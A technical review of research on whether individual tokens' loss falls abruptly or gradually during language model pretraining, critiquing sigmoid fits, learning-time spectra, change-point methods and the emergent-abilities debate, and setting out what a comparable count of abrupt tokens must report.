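
Wang and colleagues fit a single step to each token's loss over training, whereas POLCA splits the loss into parts and looks for sudden changes in them. They claim that a token's loss usually stays on a plateau, drops over a short stretch of training and settles on a lower plateau. On their account, the mean loss falls as a power law because the losses of different tokens drop at different times. Their models have up to 6 billion parameters, far more than those used to test POLCA, and are trained on an industrial mix of Chinese, English, mathematics and code.

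The fitted times account well for the slope of the mean loss. But the same calculation would also work if most tokens improved slowly, and the study doesn't report how many tokens drop suddenly.

### Fitting the step

The fitted curve is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, had used sigmoids to describe how whole skills emerge on artificial parity tasks. Wang and colleagues apply the shape to single tokens in real text:

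ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here *a* is the position on the horizontal axis, for example the training step. Each token gets its own four numbers:

- τ is the learning time, when half of the drop is done.
- λ is the sharpness. A larger λ means a faster drop.
- Δ is the size of the drop.
- ℓ_post is the loss on the lower plateau.

σ is 0.1 when its input is −2.2 and 0.9 when its input is 2.2, so the transition width, from 10% to 90% of the drop, is 4.39/λ. For example, if a token's loss falls from 5 nats to 1 with a learning time of 100 and a sharpness λ of 0.313, the loss is 4.6 nats at position 93, 3 at position 100 and 1.4 at position 107, giving a transition width of 14 units.

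The rate at which the fitted loss falls is

Δ × λ × σ(λ(a − τ)) × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

which Wang and colleagues call the token's learning pulse. It is a symmetrical bump, Δλ/4 high at the learning time, and the area under it is Δ. In the example the loss falls fastest at position 100, by 0.313 nats per unit. At positions 93 and 107 it falls at about a third of that rate.

The researchers also let Δ be negative, so that the fitted curve can step upward for a token whose loss rises. They describe the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the main change from a noisy curve and don't claim that losses follow it exactly.

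### From pulses to the slope of the mean

The slope of the mean loss is the average of all the pulses. Wang and colleagues then simplify. They shift every pulse so that its center is at zero, average them into one shared pulse *g*, and use that pulse for every token. The slope of the mean becomes

−L′(a) ≈ Σ p(τ) × g(a − τ)

where the sum runs over all learning times and p(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ. They call *p* the learning-time spectrum. Combining two functions in this way is known as convolution, and its effect here is to blur the spread of learning times by the width of the pulse.

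Suppose, for example, that there are 2,000 tokens, and that 420/*k* of them have their learning time in interval *k* of training, which means 420 in the first interval and 210 in the second. Each token's loss falls by 2 nats in total. In the narrow version, the loss falls by 0.5 nats in the interval before the learning time, 1 nat in the interval containing it, and 0.5 nats in the interval after. In the wide version, it falls by 0.4 nats in each of five intervals.

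| Interval | Tokens with their learning time here | 2 nats × their share | Fall in the mean, narrow pulse | Fall in the mean, wide pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 140 | 0.140 | 0.149 | 0.192 |
| 4 | 105 | 0.105 | 0.109 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 84 | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.092 |

In interval 4 of the narrow version, loss falls by the last 0.5 nats on each of the 140 tokens from interval 3, by 1 nat on each of the 105 tokens at their learning time, and by the first 0.5 nats on each of the 84 tokens from interval 5. The total is 217 nats over 2,000 tokens, or 0.109 nats per token.

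With the narrow pulse, the slope of the mean loss at any point in training is nearly proportional to the number of tokens being learned at that point. Wang and colleagues use this to explain the power law. If the number of tokens learned at each point falls as τ^−(α+1), the slope does too, and the loss above its floor falls as τ^−α.

The formula is just as exact for the wide pulse, though, and by interval 5 the two versions differ by only 7%. The calculation requires tokens to share a pulse, but the pulse can be long. A successful reconstruction therefore supports the claim that tokens differ mainly in when they improve, but gives little evidence of how suddenly each one improves.

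### The runs

The researchers fitted sigmoids along three axes.

| Horizontal axis | Models trained | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training step | one 1.5-billion-parameter model, on about 300 billion tokens | the model |
| Amount of training data | 50 runs, on 1 to 35 billion tokens | the model's architecture |
| Model size | 60 runs | 10 billion training tokens |

They measure model size by the computation per token, excluding the embedding parameters. For the second and third axes, they tuned the training settings and kept the best loss at each budget or size. Each point on a token's curve along these two axes therefore comes from a different finished model, as in Michaud and colleagues' plots of Pythia, whereas the points on a curve along the first axis all come from one model as it learns.

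In that run, the learning rate rose over the first 10% of training and then stayed constant. Many of the earliest drops may therefore have happened while it was still rising. This matters less for the later drops.

The paper is inconsistent about the architecture. In one place it describes the 1.5-billion-parameter model as dense, meaning that every token passes through all the network's weights. Elsewhere it says that the main experiments used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. The difference could matter because a token's loss might jump when the model starts sending it to a different expert. In a revision, Wang and colleagues added dense models with 19 million parameters and got similar reconstructions, so routing alone is unlikely to explain their main result.

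### Which tokens come late

On all three axes, many tokens are learned early and progressively fewer are learned later, roughly following a power law. In the long run, average learning time also depends on the kind of text. Tokens from books, scientific papers and general web pages are learned first, followed by mathematics and factual knowledge, then question answering, explicit reasoning and code. Chinese tokens are learned slightly later than English ones. The researchers suggest this may be due to differences in tokenization, the balance of the training text and the sparsity of some Chinese patterns.

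They also measured how much preceding text the model needs to reach 90% of the predictive performance it has with the full context. Tokens that need more text take longer to learn on average. This increase is steady up to tokens that need more than 256 tokens of context, over twice as much as Chang and colleagues' models could read.

These averages are more reliable for ordering groups than for saying when a single token was learned. The fit gives a learning time even to a token whose loss never really changes, and that time depends on noise. If code contained more such tokens than books do, they could shift code's average without the model learning code any later. The averages would be more informative if they included only tokens whose loss drops by clearly more than the noise.

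The paper sketches an explanation for why learning times should follow a power law. Patterns in language come in levels, from simple to complex. At each higher level there are *a* times as many patterns, each one is *q* times rarer, and each takes *s* times as long to learn. The sketch goes from the number of patterns to the number of tokens without weighting each pattern by how often it occurs, but this weighting is easy to add. If *a* = 2, *q* = 4 and *s* = 2, each level covers half as many tokens as the one below and takes twice as long to learn. Half as many tokens are then learned between steps 2,000 and 4,000 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Since the interval is also twice as long, the number learned per step falls to a quarter, which gives a power law with exponent −2.

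The result depends on patterns becoming rarer faster than their number grows from one level to the next. If the number of patterns doubled at each level but each pattern became only 1.5 times rarer, each level would cover a third more tokens than the last, and most tokens would depend on patterns at the highest levels.

The sketch also assumes that a token becomes easy only once the model has learned all the patterns needed to predict it. The token's loss would then drop only once, however many patterns were involved, whereas the loss on Michaud and colleagues' polygenic tokens falls each time the model learns one of the patterns.

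Theory also supports the weaker claim, that steps can add up to a power law. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* proves it for a solvable model in which features build on one another. Each feature has a sharp threshold, and the prediction error, summed over all features, falls as a power law. In finite simulations the thresholds are smoother.

### How well the pieces rebuild the slope

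Wang and colleagues plot the measured and reconstructed slopes of the mean loss for the large models, and the two nearly coincide. For the 19-million-parameter models, each trained on 3 billion tokens, they report R², which is 1 when the reconstruction matches the measured slope exactly and 0 when it does no better than a constant.

| Training text | Tokenizer | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | Qwen 2 | 0.955 |
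| Same sources in other proportions | Qwen 2 | 0.971 |
| StarCoder, a collection of code | Qwen 2 | 0.988 |
| StarCoder | DeepSeek V3 | 0.955 |

These R² values are high, and they stay high when the text and the tokenizer change. But a high R² is weaker evidence of a close fit here, because the slope of a loss curve is far larger at the start of training than at the end, and R² mostly reflects the largest values. Suppose the slope falls in proportion to 1/*t* over 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. A reconstruction that is exactly right for the first 19 checkpoints and double the true slope for the other 81 would still have an R² of 0.97. So if the researchers calculated R² on the slopes themselves, a value of 0.955 doesn't rule out large errors through most of training. Their plots are better evidence, since they show agreement in the later part too.

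The learning times, the shared pulse and the measured slope also come from the same loss curves, so the reconstruction checks that the simplification loses little information. Predicting the slope in a new run from learning times measured in an earlier one would be a stronger test.

In the paper, the average of all the fitted sigmoids also nearly matches the measured mean loss. This match would be hard to avoid. If each sigmoid is fitted by least squares with a free lower plateau, its errors add up to zero over the checkpoints, so each fit has the same average loss as its token. At any single checkpoint, some fits are too high and others too low, and most of these errors cancel over a large set of tokens. Sums of sigmoids can also match almost any smooth curve, so the match doesn't show that individual tokens' loss curves have steps.

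### Arithmetic with a known order of difficulty

The strongest evidence that learning times shape the mean loss comes from artificial data, because the researchers could change the difficulty of the examples without changing anything else.

The task is to evaluate an expression of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts. There are 23 possible answers, so a model that guesses uniformly has a loss of ln 23, or 3.1 nats. The expressions are divided into ten levels by length. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer for 400,000 steps on 51.2 million examples, computing the loss only on the answer.

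When all ten lengths were equally common, the mean loss fell in nearly a straight line rather than following a power law, while the loss on single answers stayed near 3.1 nats and then dropped to almost zero. Counting how many learning times fell in each part of training reproduced the slope of the mean. The same held in a second run, where the share of each length fell with the square of the length. So the shape of the mean loss depends on the mix of difficulties, at least on this task, and one fixed law of optimization can't explain both runs.

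The size and sharpness of the drops varied from answer to answer, though neither changed much with learning time. The researchers grouped the pulses by learning time, lined them up and looked for common shapes. One shape accounted for 86.3% of the variation, and two together accounted for 94.8%.

Like the parity task, this one favors sudden learning, because a model that lacks a single term of a sum often can't narrow down the answer at all. The clean steps in these curves are therefore weak evidence about the shape of loss curves for a novel or a news report.

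Even on this task, many answers had no usable learning time. The correlation of 0.87 between the two runs' learning orders covers only the 5,955 of 10,000 test examples that both models learned within the observed range. The order was also less consistent for examples learned later.

### Training on what the model is about to learn

Wang and colleagues then used the learning times to choose training data. On the arithmetic task, they sorted the examples into 100 bins by when an earlier run had learned them. They resumed training at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 and made some examples more common for the next 10,000 steps.

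The most useful bins were close to the point where training resumed. They were bins 25 to 30 when training resumed a quarter of the way through, bins 50 to 60 at the halfway point, and bins 70 to 90 at three-quarters. Examples far ahead of or behind that point helped little and sometimes slightly hurt. Moving ten percentage points of the training mix into a well-chosen bin let the model reach a target loss 2.32 times as fast from step 100,000 and 5.58 times as fast from step 300,000.

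The gain came from earlier drops in loss, while the height of the pulses, which reflects how steep the drops are, stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the fitted learning time measures something real about an example, since learning times that were just noise would not be useful for identifying the data a model can use next.

Corrupting some of the data had a similar result. When the researchers replaced 5% of the training examples with wrongly answered versions of examples the earlier run had never learned, almost nothing changed. When they used wrongly answered versions of examples that run had learned early, the model forgot some of what it knew and its loss rose, but it then improved at about the same rate as before.

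On real text, the gain was much smaller. Wang and colleagues trained a small reference model, estimated learning times for 1 billion tokens, and ranked texts by the share of their tokens with a learning time between steps 2,000 and 3,800. From step 2,000 onward, they trained on more of the highest-ranked texts and fewer of the lowest-ranked. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix. That would save roughly 180 steps over the target window of 1,800, not counting the compute used for the reference model.

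Part of the difference in scale probably comes from the unit of selection. An arithmetic example has one answer, but a text contains tokens with many different learning times, and the model has to read all of it. The researchers list this as a limitation.

The 11% also doesn't depend on the drops being sudden. Texts with many learning times in the window are texts on which the loss falls a lot between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Subtracting the loss at one checkpoint from the loss at the other would find them without fitting a curve, and would also count tokens that improved slowly throughout the window. The paper compares its selection only with the original mix, not with this simpler method, so it doesn't show whether fitting the sigmoid adds anything.

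### Gradual curves that a sigmoid fits well

A sigmoid can closely fit even a gradual decline. Suppose a token's loss is flat for the first 20% of training, falls in a straight line until 80%, and then stays flat. A sigmoid with the same transition width, 48% of training, differs from this curve by at most 6% of the total fall. For a drop of 0.8 nats, the largest error is about 0.05 nats, which the noise in a single token's loss could easily hide.

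A sigmoid can closely fit a token's loss even when the loss falls as a smooth power law, with no plateau at the start. For example, suppose the loss falls in proportion to one over the square root of the training step and is measured from 10% of training to the end. A sigmoid decays almost exponentially after its learning time, and one whose learning time is well before the 10% mark matches this curve to within about 5% of the loss's total fall over that period. The fit can therefore give such a token an early learning time.

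This may be why power laws also fitted many of the OLMo-2 tokens in *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*. That study also found that the mean follows a clean power law only when it is taken over enough tokens, which one would expect whether or not the individual tokens' curves are steps. To decide between a step and a power law, researchers would need to fit both to the same tokens and see which better predicts checkpoints left out of the fit.

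Wang and colleagues consider whether the power law could come from tokens that each follow a power law. They reject this because the tokens they plot have plateaus and drops, but a few plotted tokens show only that some tokens don't follow power laws. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) gives a reason to expect gradual curves. It analyzes a toy model that learns a peaked distribution, one in which a few outcomes have nearly all the probability. The loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time, so halving it takes eight times as long, because of how the loss function itself behaves as predictions sharpen. The paper reports that Pythia's next-token predictions are peaked enough for this to apply and that its mean loss follows the same law.

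Under that explanation, the mean could follow a power law even if every token began to improve at the same time. But it doesn't explain why rare tokens and code should improve later, so it is not a complete alternative. Tokens may both start improving at different times and improve slowly once they start.

### Where the shared pulse comes from

The paper's other main argument for steps is that the pulses look alike. The researchers sort tokens into 40 groups by learning time, and the groups' average curves nearly coincide when lined up. The researchers also compare the curve for each of seven kinds of text with the overall average, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two curves of the same shape regardless of height. Every kind scores at least 0.999.

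However, the paper defines a pulse as the slope of the fitted sigmoid, not of the measured loss. All such slopes have the same bell shape and differ only in height and width. Cosine similarity ignores height and isn't very sensitive to width. Two of these pulses score 0.91 even if one is twice as wide as the other. The definition therefore guarantees some of the resemblance, whatever the data.

Averaging hides most of the remaining variation among tokens. Suppose that in every kind of text, the loss on half the tokens drops within 2% of training and the loss on the other half takes 50%. Every group average would be the same mixture of narrow and wide pulses, and the similarity between groups would be 1, although no token looked like the average. The comparison therefore shows that code, mathematics and web text have similar mixtures, but not that the tokens within each are alike.

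Using the measured losses instead of the fits would be better, but would introduce a different error. When a token's loss is pure noise, the fitted step lands wherever the earlier losses happen to be higher than the later ones. Lining up thousands of such tokens at their fitted learning times and averaging their measured losses would turn these chance differences into a visible drop. To avoid this, one could use two of the three runs that Wang and colleagues made with different random seeds, taking each token's learning time from one run and averaging the tokens' measured losses from the other. Noise doesn't repeat between runs, so only real drops would remain. The average would also show how steep they are, with some blurring because learning times differ a little between runs.

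The single-token plots have a selection problem. To show measured losses from the whole of training, the researchers divided it into ten intervals and picked five "high-signal" tokens from each. The 50 curves have clear drops, but selecting for a strong signal will favor tokens whose loss changes a lot compared with its noise. The 50 tokens are also only 0.005% of the million whose losses the researchers released. The plots establish that clean steps occur at all stages of pretraining on real text, but they don't show whether such tokens are typical.

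### How steep the typical drop is

The median sharpness, λ, is 0.313 and is the best single measure of abruptness. The transition width is 4.39/λ, so the median width is 14 units of the horizontal axis. This median varies moderately with the kind of text, from 12.3 units for code to 16.6 for English factual knowledge.

The paper doesn't give the unit alongside these figures, and the meaning of the result depends on it.

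| If one unit is | The median drop takes |
|---|---|
| one training step | 14 steps |
| 1 billion training tokens | about 5% of a 300-billion-token run |
| a hundredth of the run | 14% of the run |
| the gap between checkpoints, with 50 gaps | 28% of the run |

The unit is unlikely to be a single step, because measuring a width of 14 steps would require checkpoints only a few steps apart. Depending on which of the other units is right, the drop could be one that most people would call sudden, one that takes more than a quarter of training, or something in between. It should be possible to determine the unit from the code that Wang and colleagues released.

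The median transition is 14 units wide, so half the tokens have wider ones, and the paper doesn't report how much wider. Unless the researchers removed them, the median also includes tokens with flat, noisy curves, where the fitted sigmoid can be very steep if two neighboring checkpoints happen to differ.

The typical drop is surprisingly small. The median Δ is 0.815, which in nats means that the probability of the correct token rises by a factor of 2.26, for example from 0.20 to 0.45. If a token starts at random guessing and ends at a probability of 0.45, its loss falls by about 10 nats in all, so the typical fitted step covers less than a tenth of the total fall. Most of the rest presumably happens very early in training, a phase that the power law for the mean loss doesn't cover either. If the median includes tokens with rising losses, whose Δ is negative, the typical fall would be somewhat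 larger than 0.815, but probably still far short of 10.

So even if the typical step is sudden, it would improve a prediction that was already much better than chance. A sudden change from being unable to predict a token at all to being able to predict it describes the arithmetic task much better than it describes the typical step.

Wang and colleagues sort tokens into four groups by where their learning time falls: learned, early-learning, late-learning and unlearned. They don't report how many tokens are in each group, or how many have a rising sigmoid. The unlearned group could be large. When Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama further, the loss on 62% of tokens hardly changed.

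If a token's loss falls, rises and falls again, the fit would capture one of these changes or average over them with a wide, shallow curve. The token would then look in the results like one whose loss had a single moderate drop.

Researchers could use the released losses for a million tokens to properly count how many have a loss that falls in a step. For each token, they would want to know how large the drop is compared with the noise, how much of the training run it takes, and whether a gradual curve with the same number of adjustable parameters fits any worse.

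## How the rule for calling a curve abrupt changes the count

The number of abrupt curves in the losses that Wang and colleagues released would depend heavily on the rule for calling a curve abrupt. Researchers have used very different rules, and several of them cannot measure how fast a loss falls.

| Study | Tokens followed | Rule | What the rule can detect | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
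| Xia and colleagues | 102,350 | Slope of a straight line through perplexity | Rising, falling or flat | About 60% get a class; shares by class only plotted |
| Lin and colleagues | About 320,000 | Fitted change of more than 0.2 nats | Rising, falling or flat | 26% fall, 12% rise, 62% flat |
| Michaud and colleagues | About 10 million | Inspection of loss plotted against model size | Sharp change between two model sizes | None; "most" improve gradually |
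| Chang and colleagues | 1 million | Smooth curve with 25 segments | When the loss falls and how much it rises | 92% of 269 selected tokens rise by over 2.5 bits and recover |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues | 5,000 digits; 12,600 English tokens | Largest increase in slope comes after step 1,000 | Late bends along one direction in the weights | 35.5% of clusters of digits |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million released | Sigmoid | When the loss falls and how steeply | None; median width of 14 units |

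The only complete breakdown of tokens by rising, falling and flat loss comes from a model that had already finished its general pretraining. None of the six studies reports what share of all tokens show an abrupt drop in loss when a model trains from scratch.

None of them fits both a step and a smooth curve to each token and compares the errors. Wang and colleagues use both shapes, but they fit sigmoids to single tokens and, in a separate experiment, a power law to the loss on each whole text to predict which texts the model will soon learn most from. By training on more of those texts, the model reached a given loss about 1.12 times as fast. The two choices don't conflict, because a text's loss averages over many tokens, but the power law was evidently a useful description of noisy curves too.

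### Dating a change with two methods

Change-point detection is a set of standard statistical methods for finding where a series changes. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, applied two of these methods to a small OPT model trained for 30,800 steps on 100 million words. They tracked the 67 grammar categories of BLiMP instead of single tokens. For each category, they used 1,000 sentence pairs to measure the gap in log perplexity between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

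One method, called CUSUM, tries every possible split of the checkpoints and picks the one with the largest difference between the mean gap before and after it. The other, from the ruptures software library, also responds to changes in the spread of the values. In nine categories, the model preferred the ungrammatical sentences early in training and the grammatical ones late. CUSUM placed this change at step 20,367 on average, with dates ranging from step 2,300 to step 30,000. Ruptures placed it at step 6,994 on average, with a narrower range of 4,900 to 9,750.

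Some of the disagreement arises because the version of CUSUM that Manna and colleagues used doesn't adjust for the number of checkpoints on each side of the split. The mean of two or three checkpoints is much noisier than the mean of 20, so noise tends to push the chosen split toward the ends of the run.

A gradual change causes a worse problem. If a loss falls in a straight line from 6 nats to 1 over 50 evenly spaced checkpoints, the mean loss before a split is about 2.55 nats higher than the mean after it, wherever the split is placed. Noise alone then determines which split the method returns as the change point. Because the method returns one even for a gradual change, finding a change point is not evidence that a curve changed abruptly.

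### The horizontal axis

Some researchers plot loss against the training step, and others plot it against the logarithm of the step. The table shows two drops in loss in a run of 1 million steps. The step number increases tenfold from the start to the end of each drop.

| Fall begins | Fall ends | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis from 100 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3,162 | Step 31,623 | 3% | 25% |
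| Step 100,000 | Step 1,000,000 | 90% | 25% |

If a fall counts as abrupt when it spans less than 5% of the axis, the earlier fall is abrupt on the linear axis and gradual on the logarithmic one. If the limit is 30%, both falls are abrupt on the logarithmic axis, including the later one, which spans nine-tenths of the run.

A logarithmic axis can't start at zero, so someone has to choose its first step. Starting at step 1 instead of step 100 would reduce each fall's share of the axis from 25% to 17%.

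On a linear axis, whether a change counts as abrupt depends on the length of the run. The change that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads lasted about 2.5 billion training tokens, which is 0.8% of a run of 300 billion. It would take up 7.6% of a run of 33 billion, the length that Chang and colleagues used, and less than 0.1% of a run of 3 trillion. If an abrupt change must take up less than 5% of the run, this one would be abrupt in the two longer runs and gradual in the shortest. A lab could therefore count more tokens as abrupt just by training for longer, even if early learning were unchanged.

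The linear axis also makes ordinary power laws look abrupt. For example, a token's loss above its floor might fall in proportion to the step number to the power −0.1, from step 100 to step 1 million. This curve has no plateau and no point where its behavior changes, yet half of the fall is over by step 3,600, or within 0.35% of the run. On the logarithmic axis, that half takes up 39% of the run. A rule that requires more of the fall to be quick is less likely to misclassify such a curve as abrupt. The part from 10% to 90% of this fall takes 24% of the run on the linear axis and 78% on the logarithmic one, so the curve would count as gradual on both under most limits.

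A linear axis suits questions about how much data or compute a change takes. A logarithmic axis is better for comparing early changes with late ones, because everything happens more slowly late in training. A share measured on one axis can't be compared with a share measured on the other.

### Loss, perplexity or probability

Xia and colleagues followed perplexity, while most other studies followed loss or surprisal. The three quantities contain the same information but change at different moments. In one example, a token's loss falls from 6 nats to 1 at a constant rate.

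| Measure | Start | End | Half of the change is done after | Going from 10% to 90% of the change takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 403 | 2.7 | 14% of the fall | 43% of the fall |
| Loss | 6 nats | 1 nat | 50% | 80% |
| Probability | 0.25% | 37% | 86% | 43% |

For the same token in the same run, perplexity appears to improve early and probability late, and both look more sudden than the loss. If the whole fall takes 10% of training, the transition width is 8% of training for loss and 4.3% for perplexity or probability. If a curve counts as abrupt only when its transition width is at most 5%, the token would be gradual in loss but abrupt in perplexity and probability.

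Accuracy is the most extreme choice because a model's top prediction for a single token is either right or wrong. Every token the model learns to predict correctly would have an abrupt accuracy curve, jumping from 0 to 1 however slowly its loss fell.

Converting losses from nats to bits doesn't change the shape of a curve, but it does change which curves pass a fixed numerical threshold. A change of 0.2 bits is only 0.14 nats, so using the same number with the other unit will classify more or fewer tokens as abrupt.

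### The gaps between checkpoints

The spacing between checkpoints can determine which tokens count as abrupt, because any drop shorter than the gap between two checkpoints looks like a jump. In the runs by Chang and colleagues, the last checkpoints are 25,000 steps apart, or 2.5% of the run. If someone draws straight lines between the checkpoints and measures the transition width, a late drop inside one gap will have a width of 20,000 steps, or 2% of the run, whether it took 25,000 steps or one.

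Both drops count as abrupt with a limit of 5%, but neither does with a limit of 1%. Late in the run, consecutive checkpoints are too far apart for any drop between them to meet the 1% limit, while early checkpoints are close enough together. The stricter limit would therefore make abrupt learning seem to happen mostly early in training, whether or not it also happened later.

Fitting a sigmoid does not recover how the loss changed between checkpoints. If a loss drops midway between two checkpoints, any sigmoid centered there with a transition width below about 0.44 of the gap differs from the loss at each checkpoint by no more than 0.7% of the drop's height. These sigmoids all fit almost equally well, so the reported sharpness depends on noise or on limits in the fitting software.

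Researchers can easily check whether checkpoint spacing affects the count by repeating it with every second checkpoint removed. If the share of tokens with abrupt curves changes much, the spacing is probably affecting the result.

### Smoothing and noise

Smoothing makes real jumps look gradual. In a run with 101 evenly spaced checkpoints, each gap is 1% of the run. Suppose a token's loss drops instantly between two checkpoints. Replacing each loss with the average of the five checkpoints centered on it turns the drop into a slope with a transition width of 4%. Averaging over 11 checkpoints gives a width of 8.8%. With a limit of 5%, the token's curve counts as abrupt after the lighter smoothing and gradual after the heavier smoothing.

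Too little smoothing has the opposite effect. Suppose a token's loss declines by 0.8 nats, close to the median drop that Wang and colleagues report, at a constant rate over 50 gaps between checkpoints. Under a simple rule, the token might count as abrupt if at least half of this fall, 0.4 nats, happens between two neighboring checkpoints. The true decline over each gap is only 0.016 nats, but noise can make the measured drop larger. The table is for noise that is normally distributed and independent at each checkpoint.

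| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that the gradual token counts as abrupt |
|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | Almost zero |
| 0.10 nats | About 15% |
| 0.20 nats | About 99% |

A modest difference in noise can therefore determine almost the entire count. It could also create false differences between kinds of text. If losses on code were twice as noisy as losses on novels, code would appear to have far more abrupt learning even if both improved at the same steady rate.

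One way to estimate how often noise makes a gradual curve pass the rule is to simulate gradual curves with the same noise as the real ones and count how many pass. Another option is to count a drop only if it occurs at about the same time in a second run. This second test rejects more drops caused by noise, but it will also reject some real drops whose timing varies between runs.

### How large a drop has to be

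The threshold for calling a curve abrupt can be an absolute number of nats or a share of the token's total drop in loss. The two kinds of threshold can give opposite results, as with the two invented tokens below.

| | Total fall | Largest fall within any 1% of training | At least 0.5 nats within 1% of training | At least half of the fall within 1% of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 10 to 2 nats | 1 nat | Abrupt | Gradual |
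| "the" | 1.0 to 0.6 nats | 0.36 nats | Gradual | Abrupt |

The absolute rule tends to select tokens whose loss falls a long way, because even a steady decline can pass 0.5 nats quickly. The relative rule tends to select tokens whose loss hardly changes, because a small fluctuation can make up most of a small fall. Requiring both conditions would exclude these steady declines and small fluctuations, leaving only large falls that happen mostly at once.

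A relative rule also depends on where researchers start measuring the fall. For example, a token's loss might go from 10.8 nats to 3 in the first 1,000 steps, stay there, and drop suddenly to 2 halfway through training. The late drop is 11% of the fall since the start of training, but all of the fall since step 1,000. Researchers would therefore find a clean step if they excluded the early phase, but only a minor late improvement if they included it.

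Even with everything else settled, the limit on transition width is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose the median width is 14% of the run, which is one possible reading of the figure from Wang and colleagues. Suppose also that the widths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of tokens within a factor of two of the median. A limit of 10% would then class 31% of tokens as abrupt, and a limit of 20% would class 70% as abrupt, though nothing in the curves would divide the tokens into two natural kinds. If the widths formed two separate clusters, any limit between the clusters would give about the same count, which would be much better evidence that abrupt learning is a distinct phenomenon.

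### The dispute over sudden abilities

The dispute over abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models concerns the same kind of choice. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the suddenness comes from how researchers measure performance. A measure that has a sharp cutoff or responds unevenly to small improvements can make steady progress look like a jump.

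Suppose a question has a ten-token answer and the model gets credit only if all ten tokens are right. If each token has the same chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of full credit is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 nats | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 nats | 2.8% |
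| 90% | 0.11 nats | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 nats | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the loss falls a great deal but the score hardly changes. Between the last two, a much smaller fall in loss raises the score by 55 percentage points. Quanta Magazine describes a similar result on addition problems, where researchers who gave partial credit found that models got more and more of the digits right as model size increased.

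Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied most directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart. On eight of 12 test sets, performance improved steadily as the mean training loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

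To test the argument about measurement, they re-scored the two sets of exam questions using two measures without a cutoff. These were the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer (lower is better). On both measures, improvement began near the same threshold.

The Brier score also fell somewhat before the threshold, but the model was not necessarily learning the answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. Giving each option 25% lowers the score to 0.75 without making the model any better at identifying the right answer.

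These results make it less likely that the accuracy metric alone created the threshold. However, Du and colleagues describe performance as climbing gradually once the loss is below 2.2, so only the start of the improvement is sudden. They plot performance against mean loss, which falls slowly late in training, so a short stretch of the horizontal axis may cover hundreds of billions of tokens. A probability can also stay nearly flat while the loss falls by several nats, as in the example of the token going from 6 nats to 1. Plotting the loss on the right and wrong answers would have been a further check.

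Other replies concern averaging. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to cases in which repeated runs of the same model split into two groups, one with an ability and one without it. If the share of successful runs grows from one in ten to nine in ten as models get larger, mean performance rises gradually even though each run either has the ability or lacks it. A smooth average is therefore no better evidence of gradual learning than a smooth mean loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers both concerns and recommends replacing accuracy with a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, and looking for internal changes that come before the visible jump.

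### When the measure is the loss itself

Loss has no cutoff, so a sharp drop in a single token's loss can't be an artifact of scoring answers as right or wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook treatment, describes loss and token-level probability as following a smooth power law as models grow, but that power law applies to averages, so it doesn't rule out sharp drops for individual tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues explain how a task score can jump if the underlying probabilities change smoothly. They don't show that the probability of every individual token does change smoothly, which is what the per-token studies were designed to measure.

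Loss clearly does drop suddenly in some cases, at least on artificial data. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) trained transformers on an invented formal language. The overall loss fell fairly continuously, but the loss on freely generating sentences dropped suddenly when the model learned to produce grammatical ones. The loss on two other tasks, unscrambling sentences and generating them under given conditions, began to fall very soon afterwards. Most of the transitions came at similar points in repeated runs.

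Whether a single curve is abrupt still depends on the measure, such as loss or probability, because rescaling the vertical axis can turn any continuously falling curve into a straight line. But no single rescaling can make every token's curve gradual. If one token's loss falls from 6 nats to 1 within 1% of training and another's takes the whole run to make the same fall from 6 to 1, the first will still change much faster under any rescaling applied to both. Comparisons between such tokens are therefore safer than statements about any single curve.

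Counting abrupt tokens also brings back the cutoff that using loss had avoided, because it applies a limit to transition width, which is continuous. Suppose the median width were 14% in one model and 10% in another, with the same spread as before. A 5% limit would class 7% of tokens as abrupt in the first model and 16% in the second. The count would more than double, although the median width would shrink by less than a third.

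### What a comparable count has to state

Two counts are comparable only if their authors give enough detail for someone else to apply the same rule:

- **The tokens in the denominator.** If half of the falling tokens in the study by Lin and colleagues were abrupt, they would be 50% of falling tokens but only 13% of all tokens.
- **The measure and its unit,** such as loss in nats.
- **The horizontal axis,** with the first and last training step and the number of tokens per step.
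- **The checkpoints,** including the largest gap between them.
- **Any smoothing or fitted curve,** with the limits placed on its steepness.
- **The smallest drop that counts,** both in nats and compared with the token's noise.
- **The limit on the transition width,** preferably with the full distribution of widths so that readers can try other limits.
- **The error rate,** measured as the share of simulated gradual curves that pass the same rule, and how many of the abrupt tokens are abrupt again in a second run.

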